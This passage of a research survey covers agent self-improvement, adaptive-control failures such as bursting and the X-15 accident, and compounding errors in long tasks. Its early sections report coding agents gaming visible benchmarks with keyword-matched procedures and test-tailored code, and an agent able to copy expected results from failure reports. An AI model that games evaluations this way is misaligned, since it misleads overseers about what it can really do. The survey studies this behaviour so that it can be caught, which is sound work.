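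*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of writing such skills. Skills that described how to complete a whole task mostly made agents perform worse than having no memory. Skills for parts of tasks helped on average, and skills written as text transferred better than those written as code. Whole-task skills plausibly do worse because they include details that happened to suit the original task. For example, "Open the cellar with the steel key, then turn left" contains a useful fact about the lock, but the direction may be wrong in the next house.

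Some of the coding agents in AgentSWE overfitted to feedback when they tried to improve existing agents. On a benchmark called PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had its agent recognise familiar kinds of task by keyword and follow a fixed procedure for each. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible tasks but fell by 15.1 on hidden ones. Across five benchmarks, the average gain was 13.1 points on visible tasks and 1.8 on hidden tasks from the same collection. Luck explains some of the gap, because the experiment kept the version with the highest visible score. But Wang and colleagues also found code tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs.

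Other skills do transfer. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, had a model extract common procedures from failures that recurred across many attempts. In the best case, skills from a smaller Qwen model's attempts improved a larger one by 57.65 percentage points on questions about Wikipedia tables. *EvoSkill* (2026) reports that a skill for persistent searching, developed on one set of search questions, added 5.3 points on another set without any changes. These results are compatible with the cases where skills failed to transfer, because persistence is a more general lesson than a keyword, and a pattern across many failures is better evidence than a single failure.

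*SkillGen* (2026) tests each skill before keeping it. When other models used the final skills, 70 per cent of 120 comparisons showed no loss, and 42 per cent showed a gain of more than 5 points. The 70 per cent figure is inflated because the comparisons included rejected skills as empty instructions, which should neither help nor harm.

### Predicting how the score will respond

Chen and colleagues tried to get an agent to separate real improvements from lucky ones by having it maintain a written model of what its edits do. In their method, Belief-Calibrated Optimization, a coding agent improves another agent's harness over many rounds. The coding agent keeps a document of specific claims, each with its conditions, a confidence level, and the evidence for and against it. The claims cover both how the edited agent behaves and how the evaluator works, such as when its scores are unreliable.

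Before each evaluation, the coding agent writes down which tasks its edit should help and why. Afterwards it compares the prediction with the raw results and revises the claims involved. It keeps refuted claims on record so that it won't try them again.

In one run, the agent predicted that answering from a short summary of the evidence would help with long tasks. This change fixed five tasks but broke four, because the summary also replaced answers that were already right. The agent then restricted the summary to cases with no usable answer, which fixed five more tasks and broke none. In another run, the score changed after an edit, but the logs contained no sign that the new mechanism had ever run. The agent marked the experiment void and left its belief unchanged, whereas an agent that looked only at the score would have wrongly attributed the change to the mechanism.

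On held-out tasks from all five benchmarks, the method scored 2.2 to 15.2 points higher than an otherwise identical one without the document. But each comparison used one run per method, and the 2.2-point difference is about three more successes in 132 attempts. In a separate comparison with three runs each, the method scored 46.7 per cent on the training tasks, compared with 42.7 per cent with free-form notes and 43.0 per cent with neither the document nor notes. The runs within each group differed by 7 to 13 points, so this doesn't establish that predictions work better than notes.

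The method didn't prevent overfitting either. On AppWorld, the simulated everyday apps, it gained 33 points on the tasks that guided the search and 10 on held-out ones. The comparison method gained 20 and 7 points respectively. The document also depends on the environment staying the same. The winning AppWorld harness put all of the agent's notes into the context at every turn, which worked with the original model. When Chen and colleagues switched to a wordier model at high reasoning effort, the agent produced no output on 99 of 372 tasks, and its success rate was 52 per cent, against 69 for the comparison method.

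### Keeping some evidence out of the loop

The standard defence is to let the agent work with one set of tests and accept its changes only if they improve its score on a hidden set. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this defence to a system that rewrites its own code. Each version worked on research tasks using public scores, and the system kept a rewrite only if it raised a private grade. Over eight days, it accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

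The system could still overfit to the private grade, because it had every version's grade and picked the version with the highest. So the researchers also tested the results on four outside benchmarks. On all four, the final version matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years. But it beat the version from the 47th rewrite on only two, so the later gains in the private grade didn't carry over to every benchmark. A hidden set is a fair test only if it isn't used to choose between versions, and each such use makes it less reliable.

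Feedback can also reveal less each time the agent consults it, as in the experiments with one-bit answers. The simplest step is to remove the expected results from failure reports. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers had to change a failure report that printed the expected results, because an agent could copy them. With less detail, though, the agent may not find out why it failed, which matters more when it is repairing a program than when it is choosing between finished models.

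For stored lessons, the equivalent defence is to confirm them on new cases. Suppose a useful lesson would raise an agent's success rate from 50 to 80 per cent. One success multiplies the odds that the lesson is useful by only 1.6 (0.8/0.5), and multiplying them by more than 20 takes seven successes in a row. Some designs, such as EvoBelief, set evidence thresholds for this reason. However, a threshold doesn't remove the selection effect. If an agent tries 100 useless lessons and keeps any that succeed five times in a row, it will keep about three. Five more trials on new cases would probably eliminate all three, but they would require more runs and delay the use of good lessons.

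A fresh agent can provide a similar check on a whole strategy. Bertran and colleagues gave new agents a 128-token description of each strategy from the runs in which agents could see the validation data. For each of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, the new agents failed to reproduce the validation score. They failed for only six of the other 64. The check works because a short description can't hold memorised answers, but it wouldn't detect a missing requirement. A fresh agent told to write separate code for each database feature could pass the same visible tests and fail the same hidden ones.

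## When an agent's own actions limit what it can learn

Hidden tests and fresh trials give an agent evidence it didn't choose, but most of what it observes results from its own actions, which it chooses using its current model. If the brass key opens the cellar door, the agent has no reason to try the steel key, so a false belief about the steel key can last indefinitely. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

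Control engineers have studied the problem since the 1950s in adaptive controllers, which estimate how a machine behaves while steering it. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), Rudolf Kalman probably introduced the "indirect" kind in 1958. An indirect controller estimates a model from the machine's inputs and outputs, then calculates how to steer as if the model were correct. This observe-update-act loop has only a few numbers to learn, so engineers can work out exactly how it goes wrong.

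### A model that fits all the data

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews methods that looked sound and then became unexpectedly unstable. One of his examples is a system with two unknown numbers, b and c:

dy/dt + cy = bu.

In an oven, for instance, u could be the heater's power, y the temperature above that of the room, b the heater's strength and c the rate of heat loss. If the input stays constant, the output settles at (b/c)u, so the readings reveal only the ratio b/c. Suppose b and c are both really 1. A model in which both are 2, or both are −0.5, fits the settled readings just as well. (Nobody would believe in a heater with negative strength, but in a less familiar machine the direction of an effect may not be obvious.)

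The controller has to bring the output back to its target quickly after a disturbance. It changes the input by −k times the deviation from the target. The deviation then varies as e^(pt), where t is time in seconds and p, called the pole, is −(c + bk). Deviations die out if p is negative and grow if p is positive.

If the designer wants a pole at −5, correct estimates give k = 4. Estimates of −0.5 give k = −11, which puts the pole at −5 in the model but at +10 in reality. A deviation of 0.001 then grows to 1 in 0.7 seconds.

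Noise can make the estimates drift to such values. If both estimates equal θ, the real pole is at −5/θ, so estimates of 2 or 0.5 only make the system somewhat slower or faster than planned. Every θ fits the readings, so the readings don't correct the drift. The controller works well until the estimates pass zero, and then it fails suddenly.

The failure also produces the missing data. Once the output is moving, the estimator can infer from its growth rate of 10 that 11b − c = 10. The earlier readings already showed that b = c, so both must be 1. The controller corrects itself, the output settles, and the drift can start again, in a cycle engineers call bursting.

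### Inputs that vary enough

A small test would have exposed the false model without a burst. If the input rises from 1 to 1.1 while the output is at 1, the real output starts to rise at 0.1 per second, but the model with estimates of −0.5 predicts that it will fall at 0.05 per second.

Persistent excitation is the condition that inputs vary enough for every unknown parameter of a system to be identified. In the oven example, the readings at each moment depend on the pair w = (u, −y), because dy/dt = bu − cy. The condition requires some window length T and some positive number δ such that, in every window of that length,

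∫ (v · w)² dt ≥ δ, for every direction v of length 1.

This means that no combination of errors in b and c can go undetected for longer than T. But with a constant input of 1, the pair is always (1, −1), so the integral is zero in the direction (1, 1), which corresponds to an equal error in both parameters.

A controller that holds a set point, such as an oven temperature, violates the condition when it works well. The more constant it keeps the temperature, the less it learns about the oven. Deliberately varying the temperature would help, but users generally want it to stay steady.

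*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that, without enough excitation, an arbitrarily small disturbance can lead a broad class of estimators to a completely wrong value. In its construction, the input varies mostly in directions where the right and wrong parameters predict nearly the same output, and the disturbance hides the small difference. When the input later changes direction, the full error appears as a burst. Making the disturbance smaller doesn't make the worst burst much smaller, because its size depends mainly on the range of parameter values the designer allowed. An ordinary disturbance is unlikely to follow this pattern, so the result limits what a designer can guarantee but is little evidence of how often bursts happen.

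One partial remedy is a dead zone, in which the estimator ignores prediction errors small enough to be noise. This can prevent bursts when the machine stays the same. But if the machine changes during a quiet period, the prediction errors may stay at zero, leaving the estimator with an outdated model when the input next varies. Tsakalis showed that dead zones give no useful guarantee against this.

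### Learning as fast as the system responds

Other early failures came from the timing of the updates. In 1958 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a simple way to adjust a controller's setting θ, which Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe as the ancestor of later adaptive methods:

dθ/dt = −γ e (∂e/∂θ).

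Here e is the error, meaning the difference between the machine's output and the desired output, ∂e/∂θ is the effect of the setting θ on that error, and γ is the speed of learning. The MIT rule moves the setting in the direction that should shrink the error. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the rule can become unstable, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting is long enough.

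Suppose a machine multiplies a constant command r by θ and passes the result through two stages, each with a lag of one second. The right setting is 1. If the rule uses the effect that θ has once the machine has settled, the errors in θ follow the equation

s³ + 2s² + s + γr² = 0,

whose solutions s all describe shrinking errors only if γr² is below 2. With γ = 1, the controller finds the right setting when the command is 1. When the command is 2, it swings back and forth around that setting by more and more, because the larger command speeds up the learning fourfold.

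A person in an unfamiliar shower makes the same mistake by turning the tap again before the water has had time to warm up. The rule estimates the effect of a setting as if it had been constant for a long time, but when learning is fast, the output still reflects earlier settings. Learning slowly avoids this error but delays the response to real changes. A software agent can also make this mistake if it changes a configuration file, reads a result that the server computed under the old configuration, and concludes that the change had no effect.

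### Dynamics that the model leaves out

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had designed adaptive controllers that they could prove were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the general form of the equations describing the machine and lacked only the values of their parameters. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) challenged that assumption with a famous counterexample in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

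Their controller treated the machine as a system with a single lag of one second, like the oven. The model left out another part of the simulated machine, which responded in about a fifteenth of a second. They varied the command and added tiny disturbances to the measured output.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 plus a wave of 2.6 cycles per second | None | Becomes unstable |
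| 0.3 plus a wave of 1.3 cycles per second | None | Settles |
| 0.3, constant | Wave of 2.6 cycles per second, 0.0000056 in size | Becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 0.000003 | Looks settled for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 2.6 cycles per second, the full machine inverts an input wave. The controller has two settings, one for the command and one for feedback from the output. Whatever their values, the output wave is either exactly in step with the command or inverted, but the desired output lags the command by just over a fifth of a cycle. The error therefore can never reach zero, and the learning rule keeps changing the settings. The command varied enough to identify the two numbers in the model, but the model could not represent the behavior that this variation revealed.

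The last case in the table can happen without a badly chosen command. A constant error of three millionths, added up for long enough, gradually strengthens the feedback. In the controller's model, stronger feedback is always safe, but the full machine becomes unstable when the feedback setting, which starts at 0.65, reaches about 17.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use any existing adaptive control algorithm with confidence. Anderson regards the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify adaptive control altogether, and replies that failures like this have explanations and remedies. He also argues that a model identified while the system is running is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a change that the algorithm itself recommends may cause instability. The counterexample fits this argument well, because a model with one lag is good enough for slow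 commands and weak feedback, and the instability starts when the controller relies on the model beyond that range.

Anderson's reply is convincing about the fast wave, since a designer can avoid such commands. The constant disturbance is harder to deal with, because nobody can remove every error of a few millionths. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers developed two kinds of solution in the following years. Some required persistently exciting commands, and others changed the learning rule, for example by limiting how far the settings could drift. So Rohrs and colleagues were right about the algorithms of 1982, but too pessimistic about what modest changes could achieve.

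### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, sometimes to the edge of space. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted the strength of the feedback, meaning how far the control surfaces moved in response to a given error in the aircraft's rotation. The surfaces have little effect in thin air, so they have to move a lot, but moving them that far in dense air would turn the aircraft violently.

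The MH-96 controller adjusted its feedback without measuring the air. It strengthened the feedback until the system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and weakened it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. The controller thus produced its own excitation, and the method depended on detecting that oscillation.

The X-15's adaptive flight control system often couldn't detect the oscillation it relied on to limit its feedback. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that loose play in the controls hid the oscillation during quiet flight. The feedback then crept above its safe limit, and the controls shook briefly when a larger movement took up the play, much as in a burst. Large commands from the pilot could also overload the electronics and hide the oscillation. On two flights, the feedback rose so far that the aircraft briefly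 became uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe what happened in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, electrical arcing in the motor of a scientific experiment began disturbing the aircraft's systems, and continued for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin near the top of its flight. Adams came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft broke up after another 17 seconds, and Adams died.

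Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the forces from these oscillations, and note that the MH-96 was known to oscillate when its feedback was near the maximum. But they trace the start of the accident to the arcing, and to managers who had not required tests of the experimental equipment under flight conditions. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not warning Adams. The ground controllers were receiving erratic data within a minute of launch, yet they repeatedly told him he was looking "real good". The flight would very likely have been recoverable if they had aborted it. The oscillations would probably not have happened if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

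Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the accident by assuming that the right-hand control surface lost 80 per cent of its effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived much like the real one, although it did not recover from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller, it survived the same fault. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller, but simulating one assumed fault cannot establish that. A better controller would not have repaired the instruments or made ground control abort the flight. The MH-96 also had advantages despite its faults, since NASA judged the aircraft that carried it superior to the other two for flights outside the atmosphere.

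### Steering and probing at the same time

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the problem in general terms in 1960. In what he called dual control, every action both steers the system and probes it. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that a good controller must probe to improve its estimates, but cautiously enough to keep the system stable while those estimates are poor.

A one-step calculation shows how controlling a system can conflict with learning about it. Suppose the output is 1 above its target, and an action u will change it by bu plus random noise with a variance of 1. The controller's estimate of b is 0.5, also with a variance of 1. The expected squared miss, excluding the noise, is (1 + 0.5u)² + u². The remaining variance of b after the action is 1/(1 + u²), by the Kalman filter's formulas.

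| Action u | Expected squared miss | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.4 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 4.00 | 0.20 |

A controller that trusts its estimate completely chooses −2, which would cancel the deviation if b were 0.5. This is the worst choice in the table for the next step, but the controller learns the most from it. The cautious choice of −0.4 is best for the next step but reveals little about b. When the controller is more uncertain, it acts more cautiously and so learns too little to reduce its uncertainty much. If the variance of b were 4, the best action for the next step would be about −0.12, which would only reduce the variance to 3.8.

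If this is the last step, −0.4 is the right action. If hundreds of steps remain, a larger first action may be better because it improves the estimate that every later step uses. To find the exact balance, the controller would have to plan over all the belief states it might reach, which is possible only for very small problems. Practical controllers approximate this balance, for example by adding a small test signal to an otherwise cautious policy. Machine learning researchers call this dilemma exploration versus exploitation.

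### Actions that confirm an error

An agent that never probes can settle permanently on a wrong model. Suppose a shop sells 10 − p items a day at price p. The best price is 5, which brings in 25 a day. If the owner believes that sales are 16 − 4p, the best price appears to be 2. At that price the shop sells eight items, exactly as the owner predicted, and brings in 16. More days at the same price will make the owner more confident in the wrong model. A single day at a price of 3 would disprove it, because the shop would sell seven items instead of the predicted four.

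In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (2018), Keskin and Zeevi studied a decision maker that always acts as if its latest estimate were correct. They proved that, with positive probability, the estimates converge to a wrong value at which the actions yield no further information. They also found that discarding old data can make this policy more accurate without deliberate experiments, because noisier estimates keep the actions varying. Forgetting can therefore be useful for more than tracking a changing world.

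The shop owner could learn the truth by trying more prices, but an agent whose model leaves something out may not have the truth among the models it considers. *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines an equilibrium for this case. Each agent chooses the best action given its beliefs, and of the models it considers, it believes those that best fit the data its own actions produce. The agent then has no reason to change its beliefs or its actions, even if every model it considers is false.

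Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives a small example with this structure, though it presents the example as a stability problem. The real system multiplies its output by 1.5 at each step, then adds a constant push of 0.9 and the controller's input. The controller's model leaves out the push, and the controller learns only the multiplier. With a target output of 1, its estimate of the multiplier can settle at 2.4. The controller then predicts that an input of −1.4 will keep the output at 2.4 − 1.4 = 1. The real output is 1.5 + 0.9 − 1.4, which is also 1. The prediction error is zero and the output is on target, but the estimate is 60 per cent too high.

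If the target changes to 2, the estimate settles at 1.95 instead, so what the controller learns depends on its target. Varying the target wouldn't produce a correct multiplier, because no single value fits both cases when the model leaves out the push. But the difference between 2.4 and 1.95 would be a sign that the model lacks something, and a controller with a fixed target never sees that difference.

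The equilibrium becomes unstable if the push is strong enough, above about 0.95 with the learning settings Åström uses for his stable case. In his simulation of an unstable case, the output repeatedly returns to its target, with bursts in between.

### Probing by language-model agents

Language-model agents that reuse what worked learn little that is new, much like a controller holding a system at its set point. In *Experience Rot*, agents stopped searching the documentation after ten successful tasks and missed changes described there. An agent can avoid this by using some of its steps to check its beliefs.

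Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, tested a method for choosing these checks, called EnvProbe. The agent keeps a list of beliefs, such as whether a tool is available or a door is open. Before each action, it scores every belief from 0 to 1 on four counts and adds them up:

- how important the belief is to the task
- how much the next action depends on it
- how long ago the agent last checked it
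- how unsure the agent says it is

If the highest total passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, it looks up the true value and makes a new plan. Each check uses a step that could have gone to the task. The tests used three simulated environments whose state kept changing, one with tools that depended on one another and two with objects, doors or routes.

In the environment with tools, agents using EnvProbe ended with 43.1 per cent of their beliefs correct, compared with 31.3 per cent for agents that checked at regular intervals. In the two spatial environments, the figures were 34.1 and 30.3 per cent. Choosing what to check helped more than checking on a schedule, at least with GPT-4o mini, the old and fairly weak OpenAI model that Song and Cai used.

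They also write that EnvProbe substantially improves on agents without any probing, but their main results don't support this. Their only score for agents without probing, 38.7 per cent in the spatial environments, is higher than EnvProbe's. The comparison isn't exact, because another policy's score differs between two rows of the same table, so the rows may come from different sets of runs. Checking may still have done harm in these environments, because every check replaces an ordinary action that would also have produced an observation.

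The agent's own sense of uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. When Song and Cai removed it from the score, the share of correct beliefs in the environment with tools rose from 43.1 to 48.8 per cent. An agent that checks only the beliefs it feels unsure about will never find the mistakes it is confident in. However, the same change cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 20.5 to 8.2 per cent, presumably because it used more of its steps for checking.

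Song and Cai derive a limit on task success that makes this cost explicit. If an agent has H steps, spends P of them on checks and needs K effective actions, its chance of success is at most

η(H − P) / K,

where η is the highest probability that any one action is effective. For example, an agent with 20 steps that makes ten checks and needs eight effective actions, each with a probability of at most 0.6, succeeds at most 75 per cent of the time. Checking is worthwhile only if it raises η enough to make up for the lost actions. This is Feldbaum's trade-off again, with steps as the currency. *Align While Search* describes an agent for physical environments that takes the action with the highest predicted information gain, which puts nearly all the weight on probing.

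Language-model agents can often read a file or look up a stored record without changing anything, while controllers can usually probe a machine only by disturbing it. EnvProbe's checks were easier still because they always returned correct information, whereas real documentation may be out of date. But some of an agent's actions are harder to test than an oven controller's. For example, an agent can't send someone's rent to a new account just to find out who owns it.

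Persistent excitation also has no equivalent for an office or a website. A controller with two unknown numbers needs its inputs to vary in two independent ways, and a designer can verify that they do. But nobody can list all the rules that a software company might change, so no amount of variation in an agent's actions guarantees that it will come across the one that matters. Frequently checking the beliefs that the next action depends on is a reasonable substitute, but it only covers beliefs that the agent has thought to write down.

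After a burst, an adaptive controller repairs its model because the unstable machine produces large errors and the controller's estimator processes every one of them. A language-model agent may not make this repair. It may overlook an error that is already in its context, and after a silent change it may never receive one.

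## How errors compound over many steps

Errors build up over a long task in three ways, which people often treat as one. An agent may make occasional, unrelated mistakes. A model that predicts many steps ahead without new observations uses each prediction as input to the next, so a small error can grow. And a mistake that stays in an agent's context or memory can affect what the agent does later.

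### Independent slips

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of 100 correct steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps an agent can complete with a success rate of s:

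H = ln s / ln p.

An agent that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of 69 steps. For the same chance of success, the task can be 138 steps long at 99.5 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. An improvement of half a percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps, can double the length of task an agent completes.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues take similar assumptions from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But a coding agent that breaks a program can see a test fail and undo its edit. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault, and an agent with a fault has a 20 per cent chance of fixing it at each step. In the long run, the agent has a fault 4.8 per cent of the time, which is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2). It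 therefore ends with a working result about 95 per cent of the time, whether the task takes 100 steps or 1,000. The 37 per cent is the chance of completing 100 steps without introducing any faults, which users rarely need.

Average step accuracy can also be misleading. If an agent's step accuracy is 98 per cent on half its tasks and 100 per cent on the other half, the average is 99 per cent. The agent would complete about 57 per cent of 100-step tasks without an error, compared with about 37 per cent if its step accuracy were 99 per cent on every task.

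The formula does apply to mistakes that the agent can't undo, such as paying the wrong person. If one slip in ten is of this kind, the chance of avoiding them all is 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that revising a decision in the context doesn't reverse what the agent has already changed in its environment. The agent in that paper abandons an unproductive attempt, returns the environment to an earlier state and continues with what it learned. This is practical in software that the harness can save and restore, but it can't reverse a payment.

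*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are structurally deeper and self-correction rarely fixes them. So far this is only a proposed explanation. In the example above, an agent with half the slip rate and half the repair rate would still have a fault 4.8 per cent of the time.

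### A model fed its own predictions

An agent that plans ahead can predict the result of one action, then use the predicted situation as the starting point for the next prediction. Researchers call such a run a rollout. If each step adds an error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the total after H steps is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

When L is exactly 1, the sum is simply eH. The table gives the bound for e = 0.01.

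| L | After 5 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.061 | 11.6 |

With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. A model of a cooling cup of tea behaves this way because the tea ends up at room temperature whatever its starting temperature. A model of a pencil balanced on its tip has an L above 1 because a tiny error in the angle grows quickly. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the errors push in the same direction, but random errors partly cancel. The formula is only an analogy for text environments, where one false prediction that a door is open can invalidate every later step.

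Observations stop this growth. If the agent sees the new situation directly after each action, it can discard its prediction and start again from what it saw. A noisy observation removes only part of the error. With a gain of k, the factor L becomes L(1 − k), so a gain of 0.2 reduces it from 1.1 to 0.88. The model's contribution to the error then stays below 0.07, although the sensor adds some noise. This works only if the agent uses the observation, which the agents with belief inertia did not do.

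In 2010, well before language-model agents, the reinforcement learning researchers Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied a related problem in programs that learn to imitate an expert. Such a program's first mistake can take it into a situation the expert never encountered, where it is more likely to make another. They proved that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length, because a mistake at any step can spoil all the steps after it.

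In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues reduced rollout error by keeping rollouts short. Their agent practised inside a learned model, but started each rollout from a situation it had actually encountered. Ten five-step rollouts provide as much simulated practice as one 50-step rollout, and with L = 1.1 the largest possible error falls from 11.6 to 0.061. But a five-step rollout can't include consequences that take more than five steps to appear.

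Training can reduce how much a model amplifies its own errors. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested a neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot 50 times a second. One version was trained to predict a single step from the true state, and another was trained on eight-step rollouts, continuing from its own predictions. The rollout-trained version was less accurate one step ahead but more accurate after 368 steps on all ten held-out recordings. Whether a model amplified or damped its errors depended on how many steps it was trained to predict from its own output.

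Choosing by a one-step test would therefore have led to the wrong version. Such a test would also have hidden most of the damage when Singh deleted the smallest 30 per cent of a model's weights. At one step, the resulting model kept 90 per cent of its advantage over a forecast of no change, but at 100 steps it kept only 39 per cent.

A low L doesn't make a model accurate, since a model that always predicts a motionless robot has an L of zero. More accurate predictions didn't guarantee better walking, either. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model, and all of them predicted motion more accurately than the original at one and eight steps, but 13 produced walking controllers that failed. These results come from simulated data on one robot with one gait, so they are better read as a caution about testing methods than as a general law.

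According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), some developers of video-generating world models train them in a similar way, replacing true frames with the model's own flawed ones so that it learns to recover from its errors.

### Language models as simulators

Developers also use language models to simulate shops, apps and games, because agents need many practice environments and building each one is expensive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such simulations in *From Word to World*. They fine-tuned small models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions, had agents complete tasks inside the simulation, and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when working in the real environment from the start.

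| Environment | Next state correct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Next state correct, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Average consistency ratio, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld (simple science tasks) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

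The estimate pᵗ can be very misleading, as it is in TextWorld. Replays there worked nearly as well as ordinary play, even though a step accuracy of 70.6 per cent would leave only 3 per cent of ten-step rollouts intact if every mismatch ruined the rollout. The test counts a prediction as wrong even when it describes the right situation in different words, and these differences in wording do no harm.

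In WebShop, the simulator had to generate search results, and these drifted away from what the real shop would have returned. When the rollout started with real search results, consistency for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100. This consistency ratio may still overstate the simulators' accuracy, because it compares overall success rates and so misses errors that cancel out between tasks.

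Some simulators make large errors within a single step, before errors can compound. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the true state before every prediction, along with the code of the tool the agent was calling. The models answered without extended reasoning. When the action changed nothing, they predicted the resulting state correctly at least 97 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply when the action changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 22 per cent of cases with one or two changes, 8.5 per cent with three to six, and 4 per cent with more.

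With three to six changes, DeepSeek also produced the right message for the agent 76.5 per cent of the time. So in at least 68 per cent of these cases, the agent would have received a correct reply from a simulator whose records were wrong, and the mistake would have surfaced only later. However, the predicted state had to match exactly to count as correct, and some states depend on details that may not be available to the model, such as the clock time.

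Errors can also build up within a single prediction. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so if it invents a detail early in its description of the next state, the rest builds on it. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) compares such models with diffusion models, which can fill in text in any order. Small diffusion models produced more coherent and better grounded simulations than ordinary models over four times their size.

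### Self-conditioning

An agent that observes the real world after every action avoids rollout error, but its context still fills up with its own past answers. A language model is trained to produce likely continuations of text, and after a series of mistakes, another mistake may be a likely continuation. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

Their test requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models tested this way got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, so an earlier mistake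 didn't make later turns count as wrong.

The growing length of the context could have caused this decline by itself. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did matter. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, this further drop can't be explained by harder runs producing more mistakes both early and late.

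Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. A history of wrong sums acts as a set of bad examples, and larger models are better at picking up patterns.

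Written reasoning removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Telling models to check their previous answers worked less well, because the checks filled the context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic mistakes.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context, which can remove earlier mistakes, also helped. This suits a running total, because the next total depends only on the last one and the new number. Other tasks need the older history. *DeLoop* (2026) demonstrates this with agents that repeat an action they have already tried and get the same result. When the harness summarised the history, Qwen3-8B's rate of such loops rose from 29.0 to 57.3 per cent, presumably because the summary left out the failed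 attempt. Training the model on examples from its own loops cut the rate to 6.1 per cent.

### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Reasoning protects a model less when the earlier mistake is about the problem it is still trying to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution and told them to verify it before writing their own. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut accuracy from 52 to 19 per cent for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and from 55 to 31 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell only from 88 to 82 per cent for GPT-5 and from 94 to 90 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. On some other problem sets, these two stronger models lost no accuracy.

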